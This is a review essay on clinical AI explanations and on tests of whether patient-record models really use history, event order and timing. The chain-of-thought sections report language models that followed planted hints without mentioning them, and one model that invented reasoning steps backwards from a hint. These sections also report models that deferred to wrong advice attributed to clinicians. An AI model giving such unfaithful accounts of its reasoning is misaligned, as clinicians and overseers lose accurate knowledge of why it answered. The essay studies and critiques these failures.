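A preference for written explanations would do little harm if they also helped clinicians notice a model's mistakes. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they do, with 85 doctors and medical students. Each read 80 chest X-rays with suggestions from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. The suggestions came with a written explanation, a heat map, both or neither. Participants believed they were using four different systems, but the same classifier made all the suggestions.

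Participants liked written explanations most, and judged the system with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the one with text. But when the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants who saw only text did worse than those who saw only heat maps (by 6.2 points) or both (by 7.3 points). The most misleading text used mostly correct medical facts to support a wrong suggestion, and participants who saw it were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation.

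Text also made participants more willing to accept correct suggestions that came with poor explanations, so the four conditions didn't differ significantly when averaged over all cases. Combining text and heat maps worked best when the quality of the explanation matched that of the suggestion. Text seems to have made people more likely to agree with a suggestion, whether it was right or wrong.

An earlier, larger trial also found that pictures offered little protection. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy without AI was 73.0%. A standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations. The explanations recovered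 only 2.3 points of the loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), a result compatible with a moderate benefit or none.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations in this trial highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which made the problem visible. The problem is much harder to see in a published case study, because its authors have usually chosen a display that looks sensible.

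Studies of language models have had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which written explanations increased physicians' agreement with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained a non-trivial number of errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with a language model that cited sources. When they thought a source supported the model's answer, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% when they saw no such support. But they also resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92%. The physicians rated the sources themselves, so some may have seen support because they already found the answer convincing.

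It is still uncertain how much harm this does in practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI-assisted diagnosis, reports that physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by wrong advice, but cautions that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weak designs. The narrower finding that matters for a patient case study is that clinicians cannot reliably judge whether a model is right by whether its explanation makes sense to them. None of these experiments suggests that they can judge how the model works any better this way.

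### Language models that explain their own answers

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. Since the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, this may seem to solve the problem of the outside narrator, and many developers treat it as if it does. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on the technique. In 21.7% of them, and in 14 of the 35 on medical AI, a central claim depended on the written reasoning being a true account of how the model worked.

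In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on medical questions with ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, three commercial models whose developers have since released newer versions. Three of the four experiments used the same 100 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

In the first experiment, each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, each supported by an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with a redaction marker and asked the question again. In the second, they showed the model three solved examples whose correct answer was always option B, to see if it would then favour B. In the third, they added a hint naming either the right answer or a wrong one.

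| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the unaltered questions | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Steps whose removal changed the answer | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Removals that spoiled a right answer | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Removals that corrected a wrong answer | 31% | 14% | 22% |
| Wrong hints followed | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Explanations that mentioned a wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

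The position of the correct answer in the examples had almost no effect on the models, which chose B only 1–2% of the time when another answer was right. Barez and colleagues describe older work by Turpin and colleagues in which a similar trick lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by up to 36%, so models may have become less vulnerable to it.

#### Does a low figure mean the steps were false?

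In the first experiment, about nine in ten written steps could be removed without changing the answer. Afolabi and colleagues take this as a sign that the steps were often rationalisations, but a model that used every step could produce the same result. Suppose a model chooses a diagnosis whenever at least two of three findings are present, and a question contains all three. The findings count equally, but removing any one leaves two, so the answer stays the same and the model scores 0%. Removing a single finding changes the answer only if the question contains exactly two, the minimum needed.

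Exam questions often contain more clues than they need. Afolabi and colleagues print an example about a baby with recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which together suggest Chediak–Higashi syndrome. They redacted "recurrent bacterial infections", but the model still had that information because the next sentence mentioned that the baby had been in hospital several times with bacterial infections. The researchers acknowledge that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on the steps' influence, and they suggest removing several together.

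The test also records only whether the chosen letter changed. If removing a step cut a model's confidence in its answer from 99% to 60% without changing the letter, the step would count as having no effect.

Their second argument, that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them, compares percentages of different totals. For ChatGPT-5, the removals corrected 31% of the eight questions it had got wrong and spoiled 5% of the 92 it had got right, the equivalent of 2.5 answers corrected and 4.6 spoiled. Accuracy fell in all three models after the removals. A removal that corrects a wrong answer also changes the answer, so by the researchers' own definition the step influenced the model, and the correction can't be evidence that it had no influence.

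The test also has a problem in the other direction, because the researchers edited the question and not the written reasoning. A model that answered instantly and invented its steps afterwards would still respond when an important fact was removed. The 10% figure therefore measures how often the model's answer depended on a particular phrase, not how much it depended on the written reasoning.

#### What the hints revealed

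The hint experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers gave each model the same questions with and without the hint, so they knew what had changed the answer. A wrong hint lowered accuracy from 91% to 26% for ChatGPT-5, from 89% to 20% for Claude and from 87% to 13% for Gemini. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini never mentioned the hint in their explanations, so a reader would have seen only a medical argument for the wrong answer.

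Claude mentioned the wrong hint in 51 of 100 explanations, but followed it about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned it. It never mentioned the hint when the hint was right. The researchers detected mentions by searching for set phrases, which they note could have missed subtle acknowledgements. The instructions also asked for only two to four sentences of reasoning, which left little room to mention the hint. A model that is told which answer is correct may reasonably follow the hint, as a student would. Not mentioning it is the more serious problem, because the explanation then omits the main reason for the answer.

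Newer work suggests that the source of the advice matters. In *ROUNDS* (2026), seven models received all the evidence in a case over several turns, then advice naming a wrong diagnosis. The wording was the same whether the researchers attributed the advice to a clinician or a layperson. On MedQA, average accuracy was 29.8% when the advice was attributed to a clinician and 51.5% when it was attributed to a layperson. The gap was larger for the four medical models (20.2 to 37.7 points) than for the three general ones (4.5 to 14.5).

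Patient records are full of clinicians' opinions. A referral contains a suspected diagnosis, and a drug order implies one. The EHRWorld model receives the discharge diagnoses at the start of a simulated stay. A language model could adopt a diagnosis from a doctor's note and then write several convincing sentences about how the patient's blood results had changed. Those sentences would look like longitudinal reasoning even if the diagnosis came entirely from the note.

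#### What the doctors and lay people rated

In their fourth experiment, Afolabi and colleagues took 30 posts from an online forum where people ask doctors for advice. Each of the three models wrote a short reply to every post. Five physicians and ten lay people rated the 90 replies from 1 to 5 without knowing which model wrote each one.

The physicians rated ChatGPT-5 highest for medical accuracy, with an average of 4.03, compared with 3.65 for Claude and 3.49 for Gemini. The gap in completeness was wider (4.19, 3.24 and 2.98). Lay people's trust barely varied, at 3.98, 3.91 and 3.83. They trusted Gemini's replies more when the physicians rated them as more accurate (a correlation of 0.47), but for ChatGPT-5 and Claude the correlation was practically zero. Lay people also found ChatGPT-5's replies harder to understand when the physicians rated them as more accurate.

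Agreement within each group was modest. The researchers used an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the raters' average scores are perfectly reliable. It was 0.49 for the physicians and 0.50 for the lay people. Averaging hides a good deal of disagreement, and the standard conversion to a single rater,

r₁ = r_k / (k − (k − 1) r_k),

gives about 0.16 for one physician (k = 5) and 0.09 for one lay person (k = 10). A single doctor's opinion that an answer looks well reasoned is therefore weak evidence, even about its quality.

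The ratings can't show whether the models' explanations were faithful. The models were instructed to reply concisely, so the raters saw advice rather than a chain of reasoning. Even the full chain would not have shown them what had produced the answer.

### When right answers come with unused reasons

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* repeats the removal test on a larger scale, with six models and 150 MedQA questions. Each model cited five clinical concepts to support its answer. The researchers removed each concept from the question in turn and asked again. The answer changed for 23.3% of the concepts, and the rate ranged from 13% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 33% for a version of DeepSeek-R1.

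The concepts that models cited mattered less when the answer was right. Removing one changed 21.2% of right answers and 39.8% of wrong ones. Models that answered more consistently over ten repeats also depended less on the concepts they cited (correlation −0.47). The researchers suggest that models may reach right answers by shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards.

Redundant clues could explain both results just as well. An easy question contains several clues that each point to the right answer, so models answer it correctly and consistently, and removing one clue doesn't change the answer. On a hard question, the model may already be close to giving a different answer. MiniMax fits this pattern, with 3.5% of concepts changing the answer on easy questions and 38.2% on hard ones.

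Some of the changes may also be due to chance. OpenBioLLM-8B, the least consistent model, gave its usual answer in only 73% of repeats of the unedited question. If the removal test involved the same randomness, about 27% of its answers would have changed without any removal, and 28% did change in the test. For MedGemma-27B, the corresponding numbers are 4% and 23%, so the removals probably caused most of its changes.

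The paper's worked example raises a further doubt. A model cited DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, when answering a question about a newborn, and the researchers counted it as a concept that drove the answer. But the question as printed never mentions the syndrome, so there was no mention to delete. The model also changed its answer after one of three harmless rewordings of the question.

In another of the paper's comparisons, which doesn't depend on removals, pairs of models gave the same answer 81.2% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. The low overlap shows how easily a model can produce an acceptable set of reasons for a given answer. Readers of a case study that prints one such set can't tell how many others would have looked equally good. Low overlap doesn't show that either model's account is false, because several valid reasons can support one diagnosis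 and models can word the same reason differently.

Neither paper shows how faithful a model's explanation of a patient's history would be. An exam question is a short, tidy description written to have one best answer, while a real record contains many irrelevant entries and repeats the important ones. If diabetes appears at eight visits, deleting one mention will rarely change the model's answer, so the same test could give an even lower figure for a model that relied heavily on the diagnosis.

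### Can written reasoning count as an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a written account of reasoning is faithful only if each step matters to the conclusion, the conclusion depends on the steps, and the account includes every critical cause. They also expect the steps to follow sound reasoning, but less strictly, because a faithful account may describe bad reasoning.

A model's written account can omit or misstate how it reached its answer. In work by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted answer only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model's internal computation as it solved a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards from the hint and invented intermediate steps that led to 4, then presented them as if it had worked forwards.

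One counterargument is that no useful explanation includes everything. Barez and colleagues accept this and say an account need not describe every internal computation if it gets the important causes right. They also cite Zaman and Srivastava's caution that tests based on whether a model mentions hints can overstate unfaithfulness.

An explanation can be true even if it leaves out a hint that influenced the person giving it. Suppose a doctor reads a referral letter that suggests pneumonia, orders an X-ray and finds a shadow on the lung. She gives the shadow as the reason for her diagnosis and doesn't mention the letter. The letter influenced what she looked for, but her explanation is true if a clear X-ray would have changed her mind. A model might likewise use a hint to decide which diagnosis to examine first, then reach its answer through the steps it writes down.

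That defence can be tested by keeping the hint and changing the medical facts. If the model still gives the hinted answer after the shadow disappears, the written argument played no part in choosing it. Afolabi and colleagues changed the hint but not the medical facts, so their experiment can't settle the matter. Still, without a hint, the models chose the right answer from the same facts about nine times in ten, and they abandoned it in most cases when given a wrong hint. In those cases the facts alone did not decide the answer, so an explanation that mentions only the facts is seriously incomplete.

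Written steps can also contribute to an answer without accurately describing how the model reached it. Barez and colleagues note that writing out the steps often improves a model's performance, which suggests that the text contributes to the answer, at least on harder problems. But when Lindsey and colleagues asked a model how it had added 36 and 59, its explanation described the carrying method taught in school. Internally, the model had combined a rough estimate with memorised sums. Barez and colleagues say that shortcuts of this kind leave the account "lossy, not false". That seems generous here, because the explanation described a procedure the model hadn't used.

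Barez and colleagues recommend keeping written reasoning for communication and monitoring, and reporting tests of its faithfulness wherever a paper relies on it as an explanation. For claims about time, prose has an advantage over a heat map because it can be specific enough to test. A model that writes "the patient's risk is high because her creatinine has doubled since March" has named an earlier value, a later value and a direction. If raising the March value to match the later one leaves the predicted risk unchanged, the doubling was not the reason for the prediction.

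## Testing whether a model uses a patient's history, its order and its timing

Changing one creatinine value tests one stated reason for one patient's score. To test whether a model generally uses earlier visits, their order and the time between them, developers can withhold one of these kinds of information across thousands of patients and measure how much accuracy the model loses.

Let M be a measure of accuracy, such as AUC, on a fixed set of test patients. Developers train the same architecture separately on each version of the records and calculate three differences:

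D_history = M(full record) − M(last visit only)

D_order = M(original order) − M(shuffled order)

D_time = M(order and dates) − M(order alone)

Each version needs several training runs, because these differences can be smaller than the variation between two runs of the same model.

### Taking away the earlier visits

To calculate D_history, developers fix the moment of prediction for each patient, delete everything before the last visit, and train a second model on what remains. The full-record model may also have more parameters, which could explain some of its advantage. *Learning Continuous Patient Trajectories from Electronic Health Records* (2026) checks for this. The model kept most of its performance when the developers matched the number of parameters, but fell to about the level of models with no history when they replaced its summary of the patient's history with zeros.

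Many patients have little history to remove. *HADRec* (2026), a drug recommendation model, used a filtered MIMIC-III cohort of 6,350 patients, 89.0% of whom had three or fewer hospital stays. Developers should therefore report D_history separately for patients with longer records, as the DT-BEHRT paper did for those with three or more visits.

#### The last value as a baseline

For laboratory results, the simplest version of "last visit only" is to predict that the next result will equal the last one. *LabTOP* (2025) compares this rule with predicting the average of all the patient's earlier results on the same test. Using the last value gave a lower error on all three of its datasets (0.090 against 0.108 on one of them), so adding history by simple averaging made the predictions worse.

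*One Loss to Rule Them All* applies the last-value rule to patients with sepsis, four hours before each test. The table gives R², the share of the variation in results that a method explains. A negative R² means the method did worse than predicting the average for everyone.

| Hospital data | Test | Last value | Best record model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | Creatinine | 0.877 | 0.784 |
| MIMIC-IV | Platelets | 0.910 | 0.855 |
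| MIMIC-IV | Oxygen pressure | −0.431 | 0.286 |
| MIMIC-IV | Glucose | −0.030 | 0.202 |
| Columbia | Creatinine | 0.679 | 0.708 |
| Columbia | Platelets | 0.426 | 0.568 |
| Columbia | Oxygen saturation | 0.078 | 0.852 |
| Columbia | Glucose | 0.052 | 0.431 |

On MIMIC-IV, no record model predicted creatinine or platelets as accurately as the simple rule of repeating the patient's last value. This doesn't prove that the models ignored history. ORA, the model the paper introduces, sorts values into broad bins before processing them, so it may have lost precision that the simple rule kept.

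The models' wins over repeating the last value need the same caution, because that rule predicts poorly when a result swings widely. A better rule moves the prediction part of the way back towards the average. If consecutive results have the same mean and spread and a correlation of ρ, repeating the last value gives R² = 2ρ − 1, while the best straight-line prediction from it gives R² = ρ². For glucose on MIMIC-IV, repeating the last value gave an R² of −0.030, which implies that ρ is about 0.485 and ρ² about 0.24. The best record model reached 0.202, so a straight line fitted to the last value alone might have beaten all of them. For oxygen pressure, the same calculation gives only 0.08, well below the models' 0.286, so there the models did gain from something besides the last value, which could have been the patient's history or other current data.

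#### Repeated codes

Copying old entries forward also works for chronic diagnoses, such as COPD in the DT-BEHRT case. Suppose 100 patients have a dementia code at their next visit, and 90 of them already had one. A program that copies every old code forward will find those 90 and miss the 10 new cases. It satisfies claim 1 because it uses earlier visits, even though it does no reasoning.

Rajamohan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale*, trained a transformer on records from a New York health system with 1.29 million patients in the cohort. They propose a measure that exposes copying, the on-time rate:

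r = TP(by first diagnosis) / TP(total)

The on-time rate is the share of patients the model flags no later than their first recorded diagnosis, out of all patients who develop the disease and are flagged at any point. The copying program would have an on-time rate of zero.

The researchers then changed the training so that a code counted for less the more often it had already appeared. With their chosen setting, each earlier appearance halved its weight, down to a fixed minimum. Stronger penalties generally raised the on-time rate for dementia and pancreatic cancer but lowered overall precision and recall. This suggests that part of the model's original score came from repeating known diagnoses.

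For their main test, Rajamohan and colleagues excluded patients whose history already contained the disease and patients first diagnosed within a year of the prediction. The AUC for dementia was 0.814 over two years and 0.781 over five, compared with 0.731 and 0.721 for a comparison transformer. They don't report the same test without the exclusions, so we don't know how much including those patients would inflate the AUC. The exclusions are easy to copy, and a paper that claims to predict disease progression should use them.

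### Shuffling the order

An order-shuffle test keeps a patient's events but scrambles their sequence. Developers should move whole visits and leave the codes within each visit together. *Memorize and Rank* (2025), which adapts language models to predict diagnoses, makes the same distinction, describing an ideal model as one that preserves the order between visits and ignores the order within them. Keeping the latest visit in place also helps, because otherwise a model that merely favours the latest visit will lose accuracy too, as RETAIN might have done when its developers reversed one patient's record.

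Many papers shuffle only at test time. They take a trained model f, leave its parameters alone, and compare its accuracy on the original records x with its average accuracy over K random shuffles π_k:

S_order = M(f, x) − (1/K) Σ_k M(f, π_k(x))

Shuffling records only at test time measures how much the trained model depends on order, but it also gives the model a kind of input it has never seen. Suppose that only a history of diabetes matters for some outcome, and that diabetes codes usually come near the end of a record. A model could learn to check only the last few entries. Shuffling would then lower its AUC, say from 0.85 to 0.70. But a model trained on shuffled records would learn to check every entry and could still reach 0.85. S_order, the drop caused by shuffling at test time, would be 0.15, while D_order, the difference between the two trained models, would be zero because predicting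 the outcome doesn't require knowing the order.

*Temporal Fusion Nexus* (2026) tested a model for kidney transplant patients by shuffling their records at test time. The model's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.71 for loss of the transplant within 90 days, and from 0.85 to 0.63 for rejection. Its developers concluded that this "confirms" that the model used sequential patterns. The drop does show that the model depended on order, but the error in reconstructing the patients' data also tripled, from 0.31 to 0.96, which suggests that the shuffled records were unlike the training data. That mismatch probably caused some of the drop in AUC, and only retraining the model could show how much.

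The size of the fall also depends heavily on the model. *Large language models surpass domain-specific architectures for antepartum electronic fetal monitoring analysis* (2025) applies shuffling to recordings from pregnancies. The AUC of one language model fell from 0.849 to 0.813, while that of a specialised network fell from 0.824 to 0.675. The specialised network depended far more on order, even though the recordings contained the same information about order for both models, and it was slightly less accurate before shuffling.

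### A model that used order and still lost

*Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* combines a shuffle test with strong comparison models. The researchers trained models on 570,125 patients from the Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD), a database of UK general practice records, and tested them on 63,347. All the patients were 65 or over on 1 April 2019, and about 20% had an emergency hospital admission in the following year, which the models had to predict.

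The sequence model, TG-CNN, represents a patient's events as a graph and weights each link by exp(−γt), where t is the time between events and the model learns γ. The comparison models were a random forest and LASSO, a logistic regression that drops uninformative inputs. Both used demographics and yes-or-no entries for 190 conditions and 802 types of prescription, with no order or dates.

| Model | Order and dates? | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, test set | Calibration slope |
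|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | No | 0.705 | 0.733 | 0.817 |
| Random forest | No | 0.734 | 0.710 | 0.759 |
| TG-CNN | Yes | 0.712 | 0.702 | 0.391 |

The models ranked differently in cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data for testing, than they did on the final test set. This may be because the researchers weighted rare outcomes differently in the two evaluations. LASSO's exact lead is therefore not very reliable, but in both evaluations at least one model without any information about order beat TG-CNN by more than 0.02.

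The ideal calibration slope is 1, and TG-CNN's slope of 0.391 means its risk estimates were much too extreme. But TG-CNN did slightly better than the others on another calibration measure, the average gap between predicted and actual rates (0.008, against 0.013 for LASSO).

The researchers then scrambled the order of each test patient's events 50 times and ran the trained TG-CNN on every version. AUC, precision and accuracy all fell and calibration got worse, so TG-CNN does use order. The researchers describe the test as isolating the effect of event order, but some of the loss may come from unfamiliar input because they didn't retrain the model.

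However, recall, the share of admitted patients whom the model flags, rose when the events were out of order. The researchers suggest that TG-CNN gives too little weight to old diagnoses. UK general practices often record a chronic condition in full when a doctor first diagnoses it and don't code it again at later visits. With γ at 0.2 and t measured in years before the prediction, a diagnosis made ten years before has a weight of 0.14, while one made a year before has 0.82. Heart failure recorded once in 2009 could then count for less than a minor complaint from 2018. Shuffling moves some of those old diagnoses to later positions, where they count for more.

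This is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that shuffling raised risk scores in general. That would push more patients over a fixed threshold, including many who were never admitted. The falls in precision and AUC both fit this explanation. AUC equals recall averaged over all possible false alarm rates, so its fall means that the shuffled version found fewer admitted patients on average at the same false alarm rate. The researchers could separate the explanations by flagging equal numbers of patients with and without shuffling, then checking whether the admitted patients found only with shuffling have important diagnoses that appear only once, long ago.

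The study shows that using order, gaining from order and reasoning well about order are different. A model uses order if scrambling the events changes its output. It gains from order if it predicts better than a good model that isn't given the order. It reasons well about order if its output changes with the sequence of events in the way a clinician would expect. TG-CNN used order but didn't gain enough from it to match a regression. If the researchers are right about old diagnoses, it also used order in a way that made it miss sick patients.

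The researchers acknowledge that the result applies to one architecture and one outcome. TG-CNN reached its lowest validation error after a single pass through the training data, so a better-trained sequence model might make better use of the same records. The researchers also suspect that admission within a year depends mostly on which conditions and drugs a patient has, and that order would matter more for outcomes such as a flare-up of a specific disease.

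### Adding the dates

Before testing claim 3, developers should check that the model receives more than the order of events. *FoMoH* (2025), which compares record models, lists each one's inputs. Its Llama-based model gets no dates, and neither does the main version of RETAIN.

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, ran the retraining version of the timing test. They trained a separate transformer for each way of representing time, on records from a children's hospital in Toronto, and compared them on 74 prediction tasks. The average differences from a model that received only the order of events were:

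| Information about time | Change in AUC |
|---|---|
| Age in days as each event's position | +0.003 |
| The same, plus age as a separate number | +0.003 |
| Extra tokens for the intervals between events | −0.003 |

All three differences were statistically significant but tiny. An AUC higher by 0.003 means the model correctly ranks about three more pairs of patients in every thousand. The interval tokens lowered accuracy even though they contained real information about time, so a paper can't support claim 3 just by pointing out that its model receives dates.

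The results may understate how useful dates can be. In the pre-training data, half the patients had records spanning a day or less, so there was often no interval between visits for a model to use. The order of events can also reveal time indirectly, since a long series of daily blood tests implies a long stay. When Guo and colleagues applied their models to 13 tasks in adult intensive care data, the difference between the position and token methods shrank from 0.007 to 0.002 and was no longer significant. They think positions based on children's ages didn't carry over to adults.

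### Language models and multi-visit records

Developers rarely retrain a large language model for each version of a record, so most tests change only the text that the model receives. Xiang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *ObGynLongBench*, wrote 1,500 multiple-choice questions about decisions in 976 real pregnancies. They gave 17 models either the key evidence, all records from the day of the decision, or the full history up to that point. These are the percentages of correct answers for four of the models:

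| Model | Key evidence | Same-day records | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 79.1 | 67.1 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 75.4 | 52.7 | 59.4 |
| Hulu-Med-30A3 | 74.9 | 55.8 | 53.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 64.0 | 48.1 | 41.3 |

Full history helped 14 of the 17 models, and the median gain across all 17 was 3.0 points. Every model did much better when given only the key evidence, so the models often failed to find or use relevant facts that were in the full history. Accuracy also fell as records got longer. Xiang and colleagues write that models with context windows (the maximum length of text they can process) below 256,000 tokens did worse with full history. That was true of three medical models, but two general models with windows of 131,000 tokens gained 4.6 and 2.5 points. All 17 were small or fast models, and the strongest current models may make better use of a long record.

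In *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*, Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026) varied how far back in a patient's history the evidence for a question lay. They used 100 patient histories, written as synthetic conversations based on MIMIC-IV, with an average of 29.5 hospital admissions each. When the small model Qwen-3-8B received only the most recent text, its accuracy fell from 83.8% for evidence in the latest few admissions to 36.1% for evidence at least 21 admissions back. When a search program selected relevant passages from the whole history, accuracy for that older evidence was 61.1%.

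The difference of 25 points shows that earlier admissions helped, but the model still scored 36.1% with only the recent text. That text was limited to 7,000 tokens, or about six typical admissions, so it would usually have lacked at least some of the evidence for those questions. Another small model, Mistral-7B, answered 53.8% of them correctly from the recent text, compared with 62.8% when it received selected passages. Much of what looks like recall of a distant event may therefore be a sensible guess, or generous marking by the language model that judged the answers. Developers need to measure this baseline before they credit a model with using old evidence.

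Some questions assumed something that the patient's history didn't support, and the right response was to say so. When these questions concerned several admissions, Qwen-3-8B did this only 7% of the time with the full history. A model that accepts false premises this often could also confidently describe a trend that never happened.

Simple shortcuts can also answer many questions in tests of order in text. *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026) includes a task on how events in clinical notes relate in time. A fixed, untrained rule was right 65.1% of the time using only the order in which the notes mention the events and how many day numbers they contain. A model's accuracy on such a task should be compared with that figure rather than with guessing.

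*CLIR-Bench* (2026), a set of questions about irregular clinical measurements, can be used to compare the effects of order and timestamps. For the language model Qwen3.6, shuffling the observations but keeping the timestamps lowered accuracy by 5.5%, removing the timestamps lowered it by 3.2%, and slightly altering the times of irrelevant observations lowered it by 2.0%. Shuffling had the largest effect, although it removed no clinical information if each observation kept its own timestamp. In that case, the model would have been relying on the order in which observations were listed, even though it could have worked out the true order from the timestamps.

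### From the cohort back to one patient

Even a well-run test of this kind can't show why one patient got a particular score. Suppose order changes the predictions for 50 patients in 1,000 but not for the rest. D_order could be positive and statistically significant, but a patient chosen at random for a case study would still have a 95% chance of being one for whom order didn't matter.

A small average difference can also hide large effects on a few people, just as an average attribution score can. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) gives the example of a creatinine of 2.0, which means something quite different on day 3 of a hospital stay in a patient whose normal level is 1.0 than on day 14 in a patient whose normal level is 1.8. If such patients are rare, a model that distinguishes them correctly may have almost the same AUC as one that doesn't.

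Developers can calculate the effect of shuffling for each patient i:

s_i = f(x_i) − (1/K) Σ_k f(π_k(x_i))

Publishing the whole distribution of s_i would show how many patients' scores depend on order and how a featured patient compares with the rest. A large s_i would not show which events mattered or whether the model responded to them in the right direction. Developers have to edit specific facts in the record to find that out.

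## Changing facts in a patient's record to test a claimed reason

A case study usually gives a reason for a patient's score, such as a rise in creatinine. If the reason is right, the score would have been lower without the rise. To check this with a counterfactual edit, developers write down how the score should change, edit that part of the record, and run the model again. Because the edit changes only the fact that the case study names, rather than scrambling the whole record as an order-shuffle test does, it suits a case study better than any other test.

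### Turning a stated reason into a test

Suppose a model is said to have given a woman a high risk of needing dialysis within a week because her creatinine had more than doubled in five days. The developers could test this explanation by changing facts in her record.

1. They identify the reason exactly. Here it is the rise, not the latest value.
2. They write down the edit and the expected result. If they raise the earlier values to match the latest one, the predicted risk should fall by at least two percentage points.
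3. They keep the model and the rest of the record fixed. If the model's output is partly random, they run each version several times and average the results.
4. They choose some neutral edits, which should change nothing, such as moving every date in the record by the same few days.
5. They make the same edits for a random sample of patients whose creatinine rose, and count the results.

The directional agreement rate is the share of edits that move the prediction in the expected direction by more than a set amount δ:

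A = (1/N) Σ_i 1[ d_i (f(x̃_i) − f(x_i)) > δ ]

Here f(x_i) is the prediction for patient i's real record and f(x̃_i) is the prediction for the edited one. The expected direction d_i is +1 if the prediction should rise and −1 if it should fall, and 1[...] is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For neutral edits, the developers report how often the prediction moves by more than δ in either direction.

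Suppose, with invented numbers, that the edit lowers the predicted risk by more than two points in 150 of 200 patients, while neutral edits move it that much, up or down, in 10 of 200. Agreement is then 75%, with a margin of error of about six points. If neutral edits raise and lower the risk equally often, instability alone would produce a fall of that size in only about 2.5% of patients. If neutral edits instead moved the risk that much in 120 of 200 patients, instability alone would produce such a fall in about 30%, and the same 75% agreement would be much weaker evidence.

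*Feedback-Robust AI for Patient Knowledge Graphs* (2026) sets out a similar test for models that process bedside signals. It uses edits that change the heart rate, neutral edits that change the height of the waves, and sham edits that run the same editing program without changing the rate. To pass, a model must respond to heart rate in the expected direction, and must change fewer than 5% of its decisions after sham edits and fewer than 10% after neutral ones. The upper end of the confidence interval must be below these limits, so a model can't pass just because the sample was small.

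Some current models are stable under at least one kind of neutral edit. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) compares answers to the same complaint worded in different styles, across 115,200 calls to eight models. In its main analysis of five frontier models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, the style did not alter the diagnosis.

### Two patients with a creatinine of 2.1

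Two patients can have the same latest creatinine, 2.1 mg/dL, but different diagnoses. The first patient's creatinine rose from 0.9 through 1.4 to 2.1 in five days. Doctors normally diagnose acute kidney injury when creatinine reaches 1.5 times its usual level within a week, and this patient's reached 2.3 times. The second patient's creatinine has been close to 2.1 for a year, and this patient has stable chronic kidney disease. A model that follows kidney function over time should distinguish the two patients, while one that uses only the last value cannot.

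The two patients will also differ in age, drugs and other illnesses, so comparing their scores isn't enough. The developers can instead change 0.9 and 1.4 to 2.1 in the first patient's record. The table shows how four simple models would respond, if each gives a higher risk when its number is higher.

| What the model uses | Original (0.9, 1.4, 2.1) | Edited (2.1, 2.1, 2.1) | Predicted risk after the edit |
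|---|---|---|---|
| Latest value | 2.1 | 2.1 | Unchanged |
| Highest value | 2.1 | 2.1 | Unchanged |
| Average value | 1.47 | 2.1 | Rises |
| Latest minus first | 1.2 | 0 | Falls, as expected |

The model that uses the average satisfies claim 1, since it uses earlier visits, but it fails claim 4 because it rates the patient with the sudden rise as the healthier one.

A model could still pass this test for the wrong reason. Low creatinine can be a sign of muscle loss, so a model might treat the early 0.9 as dangerous in itself. Three more edits help to exclude this and other shortcuts:

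- **0.9, 0.9, 0.9.** The risk should fall, because the kidneys are now healthy throughout. A model that only treats low early values as dangerous won't lower it.
- **3.3, 2.7, 2.1.** The risk should again fall, because the patient is recovering. A model that measures the size of a change but ignores its direction will leave the risk the same, since the first and last values still differ by 1.2.
- **The original values, spread over three years.** The risk of dialysis within a week should fall. This edit tests claim 3, about the time between visits.

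Whether a change to the record should raise or lower the predicted risk depends on the outcome. A sudden rise clearly increases the risk of dialysis within a week, but the risk of kidney failure within five years could be higher in the patient with chronic disease, because acute injury often heals. Developers should therefore choose an outcome for which clinicians agree on the expected direction before running the model.

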